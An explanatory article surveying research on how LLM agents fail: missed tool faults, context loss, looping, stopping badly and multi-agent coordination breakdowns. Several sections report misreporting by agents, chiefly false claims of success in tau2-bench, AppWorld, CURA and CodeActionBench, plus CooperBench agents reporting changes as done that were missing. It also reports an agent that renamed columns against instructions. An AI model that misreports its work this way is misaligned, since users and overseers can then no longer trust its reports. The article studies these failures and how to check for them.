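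The study used two models from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3), and one model in each pair reasoned at length before answering. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred. An LLM judge read the tool's result and the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Fault | Agent noticed a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
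|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors. The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were almost identical, although each requires a different response, so the agents were probably reacting to the error message itself. They noticed only 58.8% of the wrong values, and even that figure may be too high, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials where the call had worked. If they reported problems at that rate regardless of the result, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

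Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. This test is strict, since even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that figure, and Kraishan's explanation is that retrying can't bring a tool back.

The recovery rate after wrong values may overstate how often agents recovered. The fault changed only what the agent read, so the agent could give the user a wrong balance and still leave every record correct. A grader that checks only the final state would pass such a run, just as τ-bench passed the run with the misquoted departure time.

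Noticing a fault didn't guarantee recovery either. For the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent noticed it. But this link became weaker and statistically uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for the model.

The reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts (by 9.3 percentage points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), and they recovered about equally often. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement, because the judge relies on what the agent writes. An agent that works around a bad result without mentioning it is counted as not having noticed. The judge also agreed only moderately well with a human reader (kappa of 0.69 on 92 trials).

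When Kraishan instructed the two Claude models to check each result, their detection of wrong values did not improve (60.6% without the instruction, 59.6% with it). A short warning did improve detection in an earlier study that Kraishan cites, but the models in that study judged one output at a time, whereas Kraishan's agents had a task to carry on with.

By contrast, *ToolMaze*, another fault-injection study, found that recovery fell most when faults came without an error message, according to Kraishan's summary. Both findings can be true if a wrong value mattered more to the final result in *ToolMaze*'s tasks than in the other study's.

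In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that can inject timeouts, lost messages and malformed outputs. So far they have reported tests only of one-second delays. They ran ChatDev on 30 programming tasks, five times under each condition. Delaying one model call by a second lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message between agents lengthened it by 59 seconds. The medians were much lower, about 14 and 7 seconds.

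Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small fault cascading through the system. But a pause doesn't normally change the text a model receives, so it is hard to see how it could create nearly a minute of extra work. Ordinary variation between runs seems a more likely cause, and the researchers don't report how much two sets of fault-free runs differ. In Kraishan's study, three of the four faults would have looked harmful without that comparison.

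### Silent failures in a working system

Kraishan's agents could make at most 15 tool calls per run. In a system that runs for months, a silent fault can last much longer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send digests through chat apps. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automatic check still passed. Each failure stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

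In one incident, a stray character in text from the web caused a request to fail, and a program saved the error messages where the system normally kept its notes. A model that was supposed to find themes in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a fictional "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent out as a routine digest. The error was explicit at first but became silent when one program passed the message to another as data. Whether an agent gets a warning therefore depends on the harness as well as the tool. The most important repair was a small change that kept error messages out of the data.

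The system had 4,286 software tests, but people reading its output found about 70% of the silent failures. Wu included only incidents that the tests had missed, so the study can't show how well the tests worked or how often an agent fails silently. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent labellers.

Most of the incidents were ordinary software faults. In the 60-day failure, for example, the operating system had blocked a backup. Only four involved made-up content, and in one of those the content came from a simple fallback program that ran after a model call failed. Wu's study is more useful for showing how long such faults can last. A review of the first 15 incidents found that the existing checks would not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring.

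### How small error rates add up

Success rates multiply over the steps of a task just as they do over the constraints on a plan. If an agent gets each of *n* essential steps right with probability *p*, with independent errors and no repairs, its chance of completing the task is

*p*ⁿ

With 99% success per step, an agent completes 100 steps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. Now suppose it catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors. The chance of an unrepaired error at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so the chance of completing the task becomes

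[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Errors caught and repaired | Success per step after repairs | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Catching and fixing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so a developer can work on whichever is easier. If an agent repaired exactly the faults it noticed, Kraishan's detection rates would give it a 92% chance of completing 100 steps when its errors produce messages and a 66% chance when they don't. These figures are only illustrative, because Kraishan planted faults in the tools and didn't measure how well agents notice their own mistakes.

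The formula also leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. In Kraishan's trials, a renamed argument added nearly two steps, and 27% of all trials hit the limit on tool calls. On the other hand, some steps in a real task don't matter, so an agent can get them wrong and still succeed. The formula also assumes that every step carries the same risk, which is doubtful, and data on tasks of different lengths can test this.

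### Testing for a constant failure rate

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. In both cases, task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends working.

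In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, is about 12 hours.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and for a 50% horizon of *h*, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

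0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The success rate is 80% when *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The model therefore predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but the actual figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. METR (2026) has since re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which changed their horizons somewhat. Earlier results also fitted a constant failure rate imperfectly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

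One interpretation, which Ord came to in 2026 after other researchers had fitted more flexible curves, is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. But tasks of mixed difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose that, at every length, 40% of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The overall success rate would be 80% at about 28 minutes and 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes. These are almost exactly Claude Opus 4.5's horizons, even though the risk of failure stays constant within each task. The success rate drops quickly at first because of failures on the hard tasks. By five hours, the agent fails nearly all of those but still completes most of the easy ones, so the rate then declines slowly.

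In METR's data, tasks of similar length vary widely in difficulty for GPT-5. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. These tasks are close to its 50% horizon, the length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed in all six of METR's usual runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

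Zhao (2026) proves a more general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. For the kind of curve METR fits, any ratio of a quarter or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks in which the risk of failure rises as the agent works. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the risk rises during a task.

Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same tasks. If the risk of failure stays constant during each task, an agent is as likely to succeed at two runs of the same one-hour task as at one run of a two-hour task, given the same mix of difficulty. The single task that is as hard as the two runs is longer than two hours if the risk falls during a task, and shorter if it rises. In METR's original data, this equivalent task was less than twice as long for five frontier models, which is evidence against a falling risk.

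This result also assumes, among other things, that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an agent, which could produce the same result. METR's figures are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they don't show whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

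### Losing the goal in a growing context

An agent's context is the text its model reads, including the instructions and all the tool results so far. It grows with every step, so the original request becomes a smaller part of it.

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, came close to the experiment that Zhao suggests. They kept the instructions for 15 tasks the same and increased the amount of data the agent had to deal with. In one task, the agent collects exam details from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The data ranged from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 runs per model at each size. These are the success rates for four of the seven models:

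| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

A longer context is only one possible cause of the steep decline. More data can mean more exams to record and more pages to fetch, and the compounding formula predicts a lower score from those extra steps alone. Some models also exceeded their context limits. Claude Opus 4.5 could take in 200,000 tokens at once, but its runs with 128,000 tokens of data reached about 433,000. The harness then kept only the most recent text, so it may have dropped results the agent still needed, or even the instructions.

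Some of the errors that Zeng and colleagues found were mistakes that agents made themselves without triggering a warning. In one run, an agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. No tool had failed, so the agent got no error message that would have led it to check the value. Another agent changed the column names in a file despite instructions not to.

*AgentLongBench* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer. It also found that, at the same total length, models did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool output.

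Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, looked more directly at how agents lose their goal. They split each of 56 tasks on live websites into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, a user might ask for hotels near a certain airport and later for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long. The agent then started the second part on the website from the last unrelated task.

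With no unrelated tasks, o4-mini succeeded 46.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, their success rates fell to 21.2% and 2.7%. Some of this drop probably comes from starting on the wrong website, which even a short history would have caused, so the comparison overstates the effect of length.

Across all lengths, the four models failed to return to the right website in 40% to 72% of runs. In most of these runs, the agent continued the latest unrelated task. For example, an agent last asked to find restaurants on Yelp would keep looking for restaurants when the user wanted a map of a theme park. Albayaydh and colleagues summarise the study as showing lost goals and loops rather than failures to retrieve information. That distinction is hard to maintain, because an agent that continues the wrong task has also failed to retrieve the right one.

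### Why agents repeat steps

Agents sometimes repeat a step because they no longer have its result. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 called tools more often than the other models, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mainly to the two models' smaller context limits. When the harness removed an earlier result from the context, the agent had to fetch it again.

In other cases the result is still there, but the agent doesn't change course. Chung and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini got stuck in a loop at the end of about 44% and 43% of runs, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7. Most looping agents repeated the same useless action until they reached the step limit, even when the prompt told them to recognise loops and try something else. Each attempt adds another copy of the action to the context. This may make the next repetition more likely, since language models tend to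 continue patterns in text, but the study didn't test that. It also found no clear trend in error types as the context grew, so a long history may not cause the loops.

Agents sometimes call the same tool repeatedly without being stuck in a loop. After the faults in Kraishan's study, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but they repeated an identical call that often in fewer than 2%. Most were trying different arguments, which is a sensible response to an error. Repeated steps are also common in successful runs. METR's original paper reports that newer models repeat failed actions less and adapt better to their mistakes.

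*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,000 coding scenarios in software projects of 10,000 to a million tokens. Each session could last up to 50 turns. After about 12 turns, the agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls.

In this study, only the efficiency score got worse at an accelerating rate. The comprehension score stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 from the smallest projects to the largest, and Qiu and colleagues describe the agents as remarkably robust. Albayaydh and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that performance gets worse at an accelerating rate in long conversations.

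Neither description is much evidence of whether the agents completed their tasks. The comprehension score combines measures such as how many different tools the agent used and whether its code followed the project's naming style. The agents also didn't have to read whole projects. They usually started with little more than a list of files, and the harness summarised older material as the context filled up. A flat score under these conditions is weak evidence that a long context is harmless. The agents also scored only 0.32 to 0.37 on the part of the comprehension score that measures how consistently they refer back to earlier turns and stay on topic.

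### Clearing and summarising the context

Besides condensing the conversation into a summary, as Codex does, a harness can delete old tool results. Both methods make room for new information, but both can remove something the agent will need. Zeng and colleagues tested several such methods with 128,000 tokens of data:

| Change to the harness | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
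| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Deletes half of the old tool calls and results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Summarises the conversation | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Lets the agent keep notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Lets the agent call tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Deleting and summarising changed the number of successful runs by only one or two out of 75, so neither had a clear effect. Both did affect token use. With summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 could keep working past its usual limit. Its runs grew from about 191,000 tokens to nearly 1.5 million, and two more of them succeeded.

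Calling tools from code was the only method in the table that clearly helped all three models. The agent writes a short program that, for example, goes through every page of a shop's catalogue and returns only the products low in stock. The rest of the catalogue never enters the context. The agent therefore sees less of the raw data, which might make a wrong value harder to notice.

A more selective method is to train a model to decide which parts of the history to keep. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) tested this on WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash. With the selected material, the agent succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 36.4% with the full history, and used 8.8% fewer tokens. With no history, it succeeded on only 6.7% of tasks involving maps. Those tasks depend on details such as coordinates, which can look unimportant when the agent first sees them, so an ordinary summary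 may leave them out.

*FocusAgent* (2025) describes a similar loss in a system that trims web pages before the agent reads them. When the system cut the part of a page that contained the answer, the agent sometimes went to another page and never returned.

Chung and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping the history and adding a summary of the relevant parts at each step. With 150,000 tokens of history, this modestly improved the results of three models. The summaries make the context longer, so this method can't help an agent that has already filled its context window.

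Summaries can also make an earlier mistake permanent. If the agent that misrecorded the vibration had put 2.46 in a summary and the harness had then deleted the original reading, the agent could no longer have found the error by rereading its context. It would have had to query the data again, with no obvious reason to do so.

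## Stopping too early, running on and reporting false success

An agent can still catch an earlier error when it decides whether it has finished. If it compares the bookings with the passenger's request then, it may find the wrong flight and fix it. Otherwise, it will probably report success, and the passenger will have little reason to look for a problem.

### The stopping decision

To stop at the right time, an agent has to know the goal, compare the current state with it, and then end the run or continue. In a loop like Codex's, where any message without a tool call ends the turn, the agent can stop without considering whether it is done.

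Suppose the passenger in the flight example wants both K41 and a friend's booking, K42, moved to the evening flight, E70, on 7 March. The agent could go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | How the run ends | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | `change_flight` moves K41, and the agent writes "You're all set" | K42 is still on 5 March |
| Missed completion | `change_flight` moves both bookings, and the agent keeps calling `get_booking` until it reaches a limit | The agent met the goal long before the run ended |
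| No check | `change_flight` returns "request received" for K42, and the agent writes "You're both on E70" | The airline then rejected the request, and the agent never looked |
| Wrong check | `get_booking` shows K42 on the morning flight on 7 March, and the agent writes "You're both on E70" | The agent compared the date but not the flight |

These four faults make up about 36% of the labels in MAST's data. They overlap because premature termination and missed completion describe what the agent decided, and missing and wrong checks describe how it decided. For example, an agent that leaves K42 behind because it never looked up the bookings has both stopped early and failed to check.

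*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a case in which qwen3.7-max stopped too early on a research task with several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and a way to refute it. It then announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction". It had run no experiment, and it scored zero. Pausing there might have been sensible in a chat, but the task required the agent to carry on alone.

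*SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent systems, attributes early stops to partial signs of success. In one example, a team of agents produces a design and stops as though the job were done, so the agents that should build and test it never start.

An agent can also be right to stop before reaching its goal, so it needs to recognise when a task is impossible as well as when it is complete. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies coding agents whose repairs run into a fault in their environment. An agent can continue too long, after it has enough evidence that it can't get past the fault. It can also give up too early, before it has that evidence or while a repair is still possible.

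### Stops forced by a limit

Harnesses usually limit the steps, time or tokens an agent can use. A run that reaches the limit ends without the agent deciding to stop, but under many metrics it gets the same zero as a run in which the agent gave up or finished with a wrong answer.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that timeouts accounted for more than half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the terminal benchmark, and for about 68% with some harnesses. When the agents had more time, a 20-point gap between harnesses closed with GPT-5.4, and a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points with GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Speed matters to a user with a deadline, but an agent that is too slow needs a different fix from one that can't do the task.

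A run that reaches its step limit can still succeed. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, an agent using a small model reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, and the grader marked 15 of those correct. The agent had presumably met the goal in most of the 15 without recognising it.

Forced stops also hide what the agent would have concluded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot and are supposed to state at the end whether they succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't state this in 70 of 75 attempts, but a budget limit ended 69 of those, so they aren't evidence that it misjudges its work.

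One solution is to record how a run ended separately from whether the answer was right. *When Agents Fail* (2026) does this for Terminal-Bench, where a run counts as ending normally if it returns without a timeout or an unhandled failure in the harness. The categories can still depend on the software that records them. *AOS-Bench* (2026) compares agents that manage their own workload with fixed scheduling rules. Under the fixed rules, a program marks a task as failed whenever a session exits with an error. An agent managing its own work may stop reporting on a task, which then counts as unfinished. On the medium workload, 19.7% of tasks were reported as failed under the fixed rules and 1.7% under the agents' own management, but part of that gap comes from this difference in how failures are recorded.

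### Working on after the task is done

A final grade doesn't show when an agent first had the right answer. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step of coding runs and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. The agents never saw the results. If the patch first passes at step *F* and the agent stops at step *S*, the share of the run that comes after the first correct patch is

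(*S* − *F*) / *S*

An agent that reaches a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 48 takes 37.5% of its steps after reaching it. The table gives medians for solved runs on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks in Python) and SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine languages). The last column covers all runs that ever reached a correct patch.

| Model | Benchmark | Steps after first correct patch | Runs that broke the patch and ended unsolved |
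|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 36% | 4% |

Claude Haiku 5.5's median on Verified was 54%. The extra steps mostly add time and expense. If Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2 had always stopped at the first correct patch, their success rates would have risen by 0.4 to about 4 percentage points.

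Not all of this work was necessarily wasted. The agents spent 48% to 63% of the extra steps on tests and builds, and they had reason to keep checking because they couldn't see the benchmark's tests. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers waited until a coding agent's own test first passed, then asked the agent whether it would submit now. It chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests.

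The same figures mean that 28% to 39% of those patches were still wrong, even though they had passed a test the agent chose. The agent's caution about submitting them was therefore defensible, although it took many extra steps. Prompting the agent to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed shortened runs by only about one step.

Missed completion is easier to identify when the agent only has to report that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents that move around and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report a completed task in only four episodes. A grader that checked only the state of the world would have passed all 399 of InternVL's episodes.

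### False claims of success

An agent can also claim to have finished when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this false success in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark graded 1,730 of the runs as failures. A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims such as "successfully" and admissions such as "unable". It classed 616 runs as false successes and 753 as honest failures. In the other 361, the last message contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

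A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, but the sample contained none of the ambiguous runs. Depending on how those runs are classed, false successes could make up from about 36% to 56% of failures. The program also compared the agent's message with the overall grade rather than with the action the agent mentioned. An agent that truthfully reported a refund but missed another part of the request could therefore get the same label as one that invented the refund.

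The rate of false success claims among failed runs can sound more alarming than the rate a customer would encounter. The last column below estimates the share of all success claims that were false, assuming that every successful run also ended with a success claim.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False claims among all success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 11% |
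| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check the result, which may discourage or expose false claims. But the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Long reasoning evidently didn't help the Qwen model. In the runs Advani inspected, the model reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

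An agent's claim of success is easier to identify when the agent has to enter it in a fixed field. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database, and tests then check the state of the apps. Advani found that agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o. The count left out two agent designs that always recorded success and 3,120 runs that ended with no status, so 75.8% isn't the rate for all failed AppWorld runs.

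*CodeActionBench* tested newer models, although on small samples. Its agents couldn't see the result from the program that checked the robot's work. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, while two systems using Claude Opus reported 14 of 38 and 12 of 41. All three did much better with their successes, correctly reporting 88% to 98% of them. If the agents claimed success every time they didn't report a failure, about 10% of Astra's success claims were false, compared with 40% and 49% for the Opus systems.

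Impossible tasks carry a particular risk of false success reports. *CURA* includes 27 tasks that can't be done, and an initial check correctly rejected 20 of them. The agent attempted the other seven and falsely claimed to have completed every one. These attempts cost 2.8 times as much as an average task.

### What accompanied failure in ITBench

The study by Sebin and colleagues at IBM and UC Berkeley compares these faults in failed and successful runs. The agents had to find the causes of outages in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, using logs and measurements. Recall is the share of an outage's true causes that the agent named. The team applied MAST to 310 traces:

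| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated and GPT-OSS-120B's as cascades in which an early mismatch leads to further errors. The counts fit that description only loosely, because an average of 2.6 is still more than one fault per run, and counting labels doesn't show whether one fault led to another.

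The team also divides the modes into fatal ones, which are strongly associated with failure, and tolerable ones, which often occur in successful runs too. Step repetition counts as tolerable because it appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An engineer may reasonably query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Premature termination and unawareness of termination conditions count as fatal. For Kimi-K2, they were 46 and 43 percentage points more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

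The study first presents incorrect verification as the most prominent fatal flaw, with a 52-point gap between Gemini's failed and successful runs, but later lists it as recoverable. It is similarly inconsistent about reasoning–action mismatch. Both labels can be accurate, because a fault can be common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones. A developer would learn more from the fault's rates in failed and successful runs than from either label.

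Calling a mode fatal also suggests that it caused the failure, which this comparison can't establish. An agent might have stopped early because it had followed the wrong lead for an hour and had nothing left to try. Forcing that agent to continue might not help.

Kimi-K2 also had both termination problems, sometimes quitting when it was close to a solution and sometimes looping indefinitely. A stricter condition for ending could prevent the early exits but let a looping agent run even longer, so it would need a separate limit on repetition.

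### Completion checks outside the agent

Sebin and colleagues advise developers not to let an agent end its own run, and to have the harness first require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) recommend in an earlier post on the same analysis that developers put the exit conditions in ordinary code instead of asking the model whether it has finished.

The MAST team had tested a related change in ChatDev, which simulates a software company. The original design passed work through a fixed series of stages. The new one sent it back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. The aim was to check the program against the overall goal as well as for details such as whether it compiled.

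Success on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. That is only five more tasks, so chance could account for much of the gain. The new design also gave the agents more rounds of work, which might have helped even without a better check. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the score rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

In a second experiment, on 200 mathematics problems, only a separate verifier agent could end the conversation. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.8%, but a clearer prompt with a section on checking reached 89.0% without the verifier. With GPT-4, the verifier made no clear difference, while the prompt added five points. Letting another agent decide when to stop is therefore not always better than asking the original agents to check their work.

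Sebin and colleagues later cite 15.6% as roughly the most that changes such as better prompts achieved, compared with up to 53% from changes to a system's structure. But in the original ChatDev experiment, better prompts added 9.4 points and the new structure added 15.6, so their case for structural changes over prompts is weaker than this comparison suggests.

An external check enforces only the conditions it tests. A harness that checks only that both bookings are on 7 March will accept K42 on the morning flight. *SHIELDA* suggests confirming that the agent has used all the expected tools, but an agent that called `change_flight` for K41 and forgot K42 would pass. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it failed when it ran.

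Some tasks have no easy check. A cleared alert shows that a service has recovered, but not that the agent found the cause, since somebody may have just restarted the service. ITBench can compare the diagnosis with a known answer, but an engineer facing a new outage doesn't have one. A person may need nearly as long to verify a research report or a recommendation as to write it.

The evidence for using an LLM judge instead is poor. The best of Advani's five judges would rate a false success from τ²-bench as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, and giving the best one the full task specification didn't help. They were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. In *Done, But Still Working*, a fresh copy of the agent's model judged whether to submit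 each patch. This cut costs by 14.0%, but the success rate fell by half a percentage point, which failed the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Advani had more success with a simple statistical classifier based on the words in each run. When it flagged 10% of runs for a person to review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The classifier also depends on a business's vocabulary, and a version trained on airline runs did much worse on retail ones. A company would have to label perhaps 50 to 100 examples of each kind from its own records before relying on the classifier.

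## Coordination failures among several agents

A developer can have a second agent check the first agent's work, or divide the task among a team. Each agent then depends on information and work that it can't fully see. Researchers disagree about how many team failures come from this dependence and how many would also have occurred with a single agent.

### Why developers split the work

According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), the instructions, information and aims that one agent handles start to conflict as a task grows. For example, an agent may have to finish a program quickly but also search it for faults. Separate agents can work at the same time, each with a short prompt, a few suitable tools and a context free of the others' tool results.

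In the flight example, a supervisor agent might take the passenger's request, ask a search agent for flights and tell a booking agent to make the change. The team needs handoffs, in which one agent passes work or information to another. If the supervisor doesn't mention that the $150 limit includes the $50 change fee, the search agent may recommend the morning flight, which costs $130 more than the old one, or $180 more with the fee. The agents also share state, such as the booking record, and one agent's information about it can go out of date when another changes it. They need roles so that exactly one of them changes the booking. One agent or the harness also has to decide when the team has finished.

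### What goes wrong between agents

In one of the MAST traces, a phone agent worked under a supervisor on a task that required logging in with a username in a particular format. The phone agent didn't tell the supervisor about the format, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the agents failed the task. Cemri and colleagues label this as information withholding, although the supervisor's silence would also fit their label for failing to ask for clarification. A login error message that included the required format would probably have prevented the failure without any change in how the agents communicated.

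An agent can also receive a message and not act on it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a team of agents building a file-transfer program. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the tests passed the next review. The tester could see the reviewer's request throughout, so better access to information wouldn't have helped.

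Conflicting assumptions are harder to spot because each agent's work may look correct. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. In one run, the agents agreed who would edit which lines, so their changes merged cleanly. But they never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined code failed.

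In another run, one agent announced where it would insert code called `GLOBAL_FILTERS`. The other worked as though that code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed. Agents also duplicated or overwrote each other's work. Sometimes an agent promised a change and reported it as done, but the change was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have checked, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

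Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. They attributed 42% to an agent disregarding what its partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. These are judgements about a small sample, but they suggest that sending more messages would not be enough. Pairs that could send messages didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't, although most models had fewer merge conflicts when they could. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

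The timing and content of messages may matter more than their number. When an agent's first turn included a plan, 29.4% of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to particular files and lines. Planning was associated with fewer conflicts at nearly every level of difficulty, but it may not have prevented them, since agents may plan better on tasks they understand.

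Agents can also agree too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting experiment in which a correct minority view on one question, Market 66, disappeared after the agents criticised one another's forecasts. In a hypothetical case, two agents give an event a 30% chance, a third gives it 90%, and the event happens. Their average forecast is 50%, with a squared error of (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. If criticism persuades the third agent to lower its forecast to 40%, the average falls to about 33% and the squared error rises to 0.44.

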